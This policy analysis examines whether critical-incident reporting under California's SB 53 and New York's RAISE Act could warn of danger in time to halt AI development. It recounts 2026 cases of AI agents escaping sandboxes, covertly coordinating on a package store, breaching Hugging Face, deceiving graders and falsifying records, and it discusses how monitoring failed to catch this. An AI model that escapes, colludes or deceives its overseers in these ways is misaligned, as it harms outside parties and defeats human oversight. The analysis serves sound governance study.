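# Critical safety incident reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early warning for a halt to AI development

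## The two laws and what a halt would need from them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) address catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both require leading AI companies to publish how they manage their models' most serious risks and to tell the state when certain things go wrong. The laws call these events "critical safety incidents".

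Some researchers and campaigners want governments to go much further than these laws and halt the most dangerous AI development by ordering companies to stop training or using certain models, and enforcing the order. Supporters of a halt have to explain how a government would know when to give that order. Incident reports are an obvious candidate for the warning, because the law already requires them and they come from the people who work most closely with the models.

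### Who has to report, and what

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text of SB 53 archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) the developer adds later, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to. If the company and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

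SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk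 that a model contributes, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

California's law requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only a large one can be fined for failing to. New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, makes the same distinction. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations, have to report an incident to the state, and face no fine under either law for failing to. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe California's reporting duty as one of large developers, which is narrower than the statute.

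The computing threshold is also a rough guide to danger. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Better algorithms could also give models below the threshold dangerous capabilities. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, though the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. In the meantime, California only encourages developers to report incidents with models under the threshold.

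The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, and its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would not have to report incidents. Both states' definitions of "catastrophic risk" also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. These limits matter little for incidents at the big American AI companies, but they would matter a great deal for a halt that had to bind everyone.

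### From a veto to three state laws

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but added a $100 million cost test (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). It would also have required companies to be able to turn off models under their direct control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

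Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His complaint was mostly about its aim. A law that looked only at the largest and most expensive models, Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they did basic things, and he wanted rules informed by an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. (A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 line in it, so the threshold can't have been the whole of his objection.)

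Newsom then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what California should do. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. It described a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies with the technical expertise design their own safety practices but must disclose what they do, and outsiders have the means to check. Incident reporting was one of the report's eight principles. The working group took the model from fields where it is routine, such as aircraft accidents, vehicle defects, reactions to vaccines and computer security breaches. Anyone designing a reporting system has to decide which events count, what an incident report must contain, who must file it and who receives it.

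The working group had fairly modest expectations for reporting. It saw the reports as a starting point for regulation, a way to pool information that could warn users, shape later rules or spread good practice. Reports of a danger that no existing agency had the power to address would show where new powers might be needed. Bommasani and colleagues noted that such systems monitor for unexpected risks and can lead to early mitigation. This is the closest they come to describing an alarm, and it falls far short of an order to stop development.

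Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the nation. SB 53 requires considerably less than SB 1047 would have. It omits the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and for identity checks on cloud computing customers. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits that was in an earlier draft of SB 53.

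New York took two bills to reach nearly the same law. The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). That bill replaced the substance of the first with a text that follows SB 53 closely, often clause for clause, and set the start date at 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore mostly describe provisions that have since been repealed.

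Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, presents it as a step towards a national standard that the states build among themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's briefing, describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. But the version that passed the state senate, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the other laws' four kinds of critical safety incident word for word. Because the three laws share a definition, an event that falls outside it in California will probably go unreported in New York and Illinois too.

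### Two kinds of halt

Whether incident reports would help a halt depends on the kind of halt. Under a standing ban, governments prohibit some category of AI work, such as training above a certain scale, from the first day, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under a conditional halt, work continues until a condition fixed in advance is met, and then it has to stop. Both kinds need a detection layer, the part of the scheme that alerts the authorities when a condition for stopping has been met, but the two layers would have to detect quite different things.

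Self-reporting is close to useless for detecting violations of a standing ban, because a company or government that secretly trains a banned model will not report it. Two published plans describe what their designers would rely on instead.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team starts from the claim that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like current techniques. The team adds that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and asks how governments should respond even if it were "only" that. The treaty would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit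 research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the countries involved would not trust each other, it relies heavily on verification. Governments would track the specialised chips that AI training needs and check what the owners do with them. A large stock of chips is hard to hide, and inspectors can count it without relying on what the owner reports.

*A Narrow Path* is a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license AI development, monitor and limit recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), and allow a company to deploy a model only after the company had made a valid safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough). International institutions would then have to keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or "rogue development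 by state and non-state actors". Requiring developers to report their own accidents would do little against a rogue developer.

Incident reports could still be somewhat useful to a ban. Any ban has to draw a line between forbidden and permitted models, and reports about the permitted ones would show whether the line was in the right place. If a licensed model began deceiving the company that ran it, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the safety case behind the licence. But the reports would only help regulators adjust the ban, and they would need other ways to catch violators.

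The two laws fit a conditional halt much better. In that case the authorities need a warning sign, and the company that would report it has been working legally and openly, with staff whose job is to watch the model. A legislature could make one of the four kinds of critical safety incident a trigger, meaning a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to act once it is met. If a developer reported that its model had deceived it to escape monitoring, an official would have to order the model out of use until somebody understood what had happened. The company would have a stronger motive to stay silent than it has today, because it could lose the use of its model by reporting.

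The main disagreement is about whether smaller AI incidents will precede a disaster. A halt triggered by incidents works only if a serious but survivable one happens early enough for a government to act before the worst. There is some evidence that this might happen. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, which is roughly the pattern an early-warning system needs.

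The argument against relying on warnings is that the failure people fear most may give no usable sign. A warning that arrives together with superintelligence is of little use to someone who accepts the premise of the MIRI draft, and a model capable enough to be that dangerous may also be able to hide its deceptions. The incidents so far can't settle this, because they come from systems that people were able to stop and study afterwards. They do show that some kinds of warning exist, so it is worth asking whether reporting under the two laws would capture them.

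### What the laws were written to do

SB 53's findings state an intent "to create more transparency", and the RAISE Act repeats the phrase. Neither law lists stopping AI development among its purposes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the aim of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. On that account, incident reports would mainly serve legislators working on future bills, but a halt needs an official who can act on a report within a week.

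One finding in SB 53 does point the other way. According to AGORA's copy of the law, timely incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if frontier models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Responding to a dangerous new capability is at least close to halting development. New York's legislators later adopted almost the same sentence, but in the New York State Senate's text the reports enable the government only to "monitor effectively". Neither wording matters much, though, because findings of this sort create no powers in either state.

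A law can serve a purpose its drafters never had in mind. The working group behind the California approach recognized that disclosure can fail. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the charge of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more and nothing changes. Part of their answer is that governments should have a concrete plan for basing decisions on what they learn, and a conditional halt depends on having such a plan.

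### Five tests

Several parties must act on an incident before it can lead to a halt. The answers to five questions determine whether the reporting duties could serve as the detection layer of a conditional halt. The questions follow an incident from the moment it happens.

1. Does anyone notice the event? Both laws depend on what the developer knows. If a model gets around its monitoring and nobody at the company finds out, no deadline ever starts to run.

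2. Do the laws cover it? An alarming event that falls outside the four kinds of critical safety incident creates no duty to report, however clearly it would have justified a halt. It is also the developer, in the first instance, who decides whether the definition fits.

3. Does the report arrive in time? A deadline of 15 days may be perfectly good for compiling evidence and far too slow for stopping a model that is still running.

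4. Does someone able to judge it read it? SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reader has to work out from that, and from whatever else they can obtain, whether the incident is an oddity or the first sign of something much worse.

5. Must anything then happen? If the official who understands the report has no power to stop the model, or has the power but no obligation to use it, the warning has arrived and the halt still depends on someone's nerve.

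The chain can often fail even if each step usually works. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps works 90% of the time and that failures are independent. All five then succeed only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If each step works 80% of the time, all five succeed about 33% of the time. Other routes can make up some of the loss. An employee may go to the authorities, or a member of the public may file a report, which both laws allow. But the first three steps of the official route depend on the developer, which has the most to lose from a halt.

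## Noticing the incident inside the company

Because the deadlines run from discovery, the reporting duty is only as good as the watch a developer keeps on its own models.

### What the laws require a developer to watch

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to monitor a model during training or testing. The closest requirement in either law is that large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the company chooses the method, and neither law sets a minimum, so it could promise to monitor every training run around the clock or to check a sample of logs once a week. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so neither law obliges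 them to look for incidents.

A company that monitors thoroughly will discover more incidents and file more reports than one that barely monitors, which gives companies a reason to monitor less. That incentive would grow if a report could trigger a halt. Companies also have their own reasons to monitor, since a model that escapes its limits can damage their systems or lead to legal action against them. Those reasons were not enough at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

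### Two months of signs

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The fullest account of what OpenAI saw beforehand is the technical report it published on 26 August. OpenAI has an interest in making itself look good, but it admits several unflattering things in the report.

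The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software through a shared package store called Artifactory, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

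The first signs came during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to break into Artifactory to get to the internet, and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes the next day and added their own, and the package store gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, in unrelated research, agents used the exposed login tokens of Hugging Face users to create files and a small web application on Hugging Face's site. Around this time, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The attack on Hugging Face more than six weeks later depended on both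 behaviours.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep (a scan for open connections) inside the research network. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym agents and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

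This is the most troubling moment in the chronology for anyone hoping to use incident reports as an early warning. The tool worked, and the people who responded to it found the right cause but misjudged how serious the problem was. A more sensitive alarm would have given them the same information a little sooner.

The run went on until the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an administrator-level takeover. They shut the system down, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the vulnerability. Yet OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again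 at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### The attack, and who noticed it

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July a Hugging Face server exposed secrets from its configuration, and that afternoon an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's production machines. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

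Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later studied the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them all isolated from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents also falsified parts of their own records on a small scale.

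The investigators agree that the agents attacked a real company to cheat on a test, but disagree about what the agents were after. Hugging Face's engineers believe the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to the reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

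Sources also differ on whether the attack began on 9 July or 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, puts the attack at roughly two and a half days. The two figures are compatible. Dubach explains on his blog that the first action Hugging Face could recover dates from 9 July, when the agents were working from an outside server, and that they entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

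Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how a detection system that uses a language model to pick real threats out of the daily noise had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. By Dubach's account, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, at most about two and a half days after the first entry. Much of the attack had taken place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose model had carried it out.

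On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a different attack. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and a monitoring tool had detected unusual activity in accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the underlying machines.

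OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

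The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack days later. OpenAI says that its own alert came first and that it contacted Hugging Face. The technical report is the more detailed account, but OpenAI's monitoring still looks weak in it, because the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity that, according to OpenAI, played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped their activity on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the breach much later, or only after Hugging Face traced it back.

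### Why OpenAI's monitoring missed it

The three security alerts in OpenAI's account, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came from trouble inside OpenAI's systems. Its chronology lists no alert for the attack on Hugging Face itself. Companies buy security tools to protect their own systems, and those tools may be much worse at detecting attacks from those systems on someone else.

OpenAI had a method better suited to the job, called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with its actions, and flags anything suspicious. But OpenAI used this monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents, and much less on research workloads such as ExploitGym, where it had removed the most safeguards. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored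 its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

OpenAI now claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and the METR and Redwood researchers didn't check it. The alert would also have gone to a company that had looked at much the same behaviour two weeks earlier and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed signs and failed to act on them, and monitoring helps only with the signs a company would otherwise miss.

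The most useful warnings may have come earlier still, during training. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had probed and exploited their surroundings increasingly often during part of one training run behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Trends like these could alert a government before anyone gets hurt, but OpenAI measured them only after the attack.

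Nobody outside the company has yet published a full account of why it let the run continue on 27 June. The independent inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, and its terms excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remains an open question.

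The reporting deadline depends on when a company discovers an incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It doesn't specify whether a company has discovered an incident when a junior responder sees it or when someone senior understands it. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using Artifactory in ways nobody had intended, but the company didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face hack until 23 days later. The ambiguity didn't matter in July, because Cal OES took the view that the hack fell below the reporting threshold, but it would affect the deadline in a similar case above the threshold.

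### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Other companies had incidents in 2026 too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic announced in July that its Claude models had escaped their testing environments and got into three outside organisations. In September, Google confirmed a breach from May. Mission Local describes another case from May, in which agents that Reuters tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. Reuters' reporting made it public in September. OpenAI learned in August of an 18 June incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

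| Incident | Event | Developer discovered it | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July (first recovered action 9 July) | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days (11 from 9 July) | 10 days (12 from 9 July) |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April, day unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | 3 to 4 months |
| Google breach | May, day unknown | Unknown | September, day unknown | Unknown | 3 to 5 months |
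| Agents tied to OpenAI, German website | May, day unknown | Unknown | September, through Reuters | Unknown | Over 3 months |
| OpenAI agents, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September, to the Australian government | 44 to 74 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI training run, outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes (alleged) | By 25 September | Minutes (alleged) | 5 days at most |

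In the Medicare case, the delay before discovery was much longer than the difference between the two states' deadlines. If the incident had been reportable and OpenAI had filed on the day it found out, the state would still have heard at least 44 days after the event. New York's 72-hour deadline is 12 days shorter than California's 15-day deadline.

The table probably also makes the companies look better than they are, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has had many more incidents than the public knows about.

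The training run of 20 September, which came after OpenAI had tightened its security, is a partly encouraging case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account, which no court has tested. In that account, an agent escaped its sandbox and reached an external chatbot, and OpenAI detected this within minutes. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes in about two months, but had not yet made a similar improvement in stopping one.

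### Why deception is the hardest to notice

People outside the company will usually learn of a death or a huge financial loss eventually, and Hugging Face found its intruders without OpenAI's help. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, there may be no outside victim to raise the alarm, and the law then relies on the developer to report that it was deceived.

Tests are the obvious way to look for this, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Wijk and colleagues found that the ExploitGym agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. That belief was wrong, and the agents cheated despite it, so they are not a good example of models behaving well for a test. Still, they were clearly reasoning about their examiner, and a model that can work out what an examiner is looking for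 has part of the skill it would need to pass a safety test dishonestly.

Chain-of-thought monitoring helps because it shows how a model arrived at an action as well as the action. It would have been very informative in July. OpenAI found that the models wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the automated graders, and it saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, had become less informative to monitors, which can't flag a plan that the model never writes down. OpenAI is extending this monitoring across its training and testing, but the method may become less effective as the models become more dangerous.

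Training could make incidents harder to notice. Part of OpenAI's response to the July attack is to use automated reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid only the unsafe behaviour that the reward model can detect. A developer would have trouble telling which had happened from the monitoring results.

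The volume of material also makes incidents hard to notice. Wijk and colleagues knew which attack they were investigating, but they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine and had to give much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's July experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents on a single benchmark. Most cheating in training is also fairly mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website, and OpenAI points out that clever shortcuts are sometimes what a developer wants from an agent. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the rare deception that matters will probably also go off often for behavior that doesn't. Staff who see enough false alarms may start treating real ones the way the on-call team treated the alert of 27 June.

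### OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring

On 21 August 2026, five days before publishing its technical report, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget, the company proposed "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". By serious incidents it meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a developer's internal controls.

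The case for the proposal is fairly strong. It would legally require companies to monitor research and testing before release, which OpenAI had monitored too little in July. Companies would also have less incentive to avoid looking for problems, because failing to monitor would break the law whether or not anything went wrong. And competitors would have to bear similar costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed meaningful amounts of computing power. A company that bears such costs alone has a reason to cut them when a rival starts to catch up.

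Those costs are also the main argument against the proposal. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules would burden smaller developers most and could build a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI itself made a similar argument to Governor Newsom in 2025, saying that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can. Kimura accepts that the proposal might help OpenAI commercially and still be necessary as models become more capable.

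The objection that a monitoring duty would shield large companies from competition has limited force, because SB 53's reporting duty already applies only to frontier developers, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. Legislators could protect those few by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, but well-funded newcomers would then be exempt from it, as they already are from the fines.

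A bigger problem is that the proposed monitoring duty covers only attacks on third parties and their confidential information. It would not cover a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems, although deception is the kind of incident that most needs deliberate monitoring. The takeover of Artifactory in June happened on OpenAI's own servers, so it might have counted only as a sign that something worse could follow.

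The wording quoted by Engadget also doesn't require anyone to act on what the monitors find. OpenAI's internal plan goes further. OpenAI says that when its new system pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. California could add a similar rule to SB 53. It would be demanding, because if the state's account of 20 September is right, OpenAI let an escaped agent's training run continue for two hours when the plan had been public for less than a month.

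## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A developer that notices something alarming must then decide, on its own, whether it counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires a report to explain why the incident qualifies, but a company that concludes an event doesn't qualify has nothing to file, so Cal OES normally doesn't see the reasoning behind a decision not to report. The exact wording of the definition therefore matters a lot, and people who applied it to the Hugging Face attack reached different conclusions.

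### The four categories

The definition is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the wording that became law.

Tampering with a model's weights, or stealing them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". One injured person is enough. Any injury from stolen weights would come later, when the thief used the model, and the developer might never find out that its model was involved.

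Harm counts if it results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That means harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to which the model contributed in one of three ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
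- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage, however large.

Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes "death or bodily injury". Again, one injury is enough, but property damage alone isn't. If a model escaped its developer's control and wrecked $900 million worth of equipment without hurting anyone, the event wouldn't fit this category, and the damage would be too small for the catastrophic category.

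Deception of the developer is the only category that can apply before anyone has been harmed, so under the present laws early warning of a disaster would have to come mostly through it. A small accident that injured one person before the disaster could also serve as a warning.

### Five conditions for deception

A company that suspects its model of deceiving it can treat the category as a series of questions. Every answer has to be yes.

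1. Did the model use "deceptive techniques"? The law doesn't define them. Forging a log entry would plainly qualify. Forcing a way through a weak barrier in full view probably wouldn't.

2. Did it use them "against the frontier developer"? Deceiving a customer or another company doesn't count.

3. Did it use them "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer? A model that lied about how much of a task it had finished would have deceived the developer without necessarily getting around any control.

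4. Did this happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"? Researchers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and deception in such a test creates no duty to report.

5. Did it happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"? The deception has to show that an event on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become noticeably more likely.

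If any answer is no, the company checks the three categories that require harm. If none of those fits, it has no duty to report.

The questions about deception and risk are hard to answer when someone first notices a strange log. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary first published by Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the law has the order backwards. Incident reports are supposed to provide the information that would show whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but a company needs much of that information before it knows whether it has to report.

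### The Hugging Face attack

The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the three categories that require harm don't apply. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends on the deception category, and three readings of the law appeared within a few weeks.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the attack might meet one or more of the conditions but were much less sure that it met all of them. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A KQED news report, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, gave a different reason for the same result, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

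Snow didn't specify which threshold he meant. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, replied by listing the thresholds for computing power and company size, and the harm thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so Snow presumably meant the thresholds for harm. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange, although it is the only category that could have applied.

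**Deceptive techniques.** In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They noted that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Better evidence came on 26 August, when the METR and Redwood researchers reported that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, and OpenAI reported that its models had written about trying to deceive the automated graders. At least some of the agents therefore seem to meet this condition. Snow testified 16 days before these reports came out and so couldn't draw on them.

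**Against the developer.** The graders belonged to OpenAI, so deceiving them seems to count as deceiving OpenAI, just as an employee who forges an expenses claim deceives the employer even if only software reads it. OpenAI could reply that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive its human reviewers. Any deception of Hugging Face, such as logging in with other people's credentials, is irrelevant to this condition.

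**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The law seems to require that a model use deception to get past a control or monitor. The agents got around OpenAI's controls when they left their sandbox, but they did it by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. The deception that investigators documented involved records and graders, whose job is to score work. If agents falsified records to hide their escape from OpenAI's staff, they met this condition, but they probably didn't if they only wanted to make a stolen answer look like honest work.

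**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The text does not easily support KQED's reading. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. ExploitGym tests hacking skill. KQED itself says the models were instructed to hack but had no instructions to leave the sandbox or break into another company. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably falls outside the exception, because nothing they knew about the test suggested that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company.

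One argument for KQED's side is that a hacking test invites a model to get past security barriers, and a sandbox is a security barrier. OpenAI had also removed the usual safeguards and used a model trained for persistence, so it was looking for something close to the resourcefulness the model showed. But attacking an assigned target is a different behaviour from deceiving the people running the test, even if the same skills help with both. If the exception covered every test of a dangerous ability, companies would have no duty to report deception in some of the settings where it is most likely to appear.

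KQED also describes a case that fits the exception better. A researcher testing an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, asked it to escape from an isolated system and then get in touch. The model escaped, but it also built a multistep route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. If it used deception to escape, the exception would cover that, because the researcher had asked for an escape. It is much less clear that the exception would cover deception in the additional steps.

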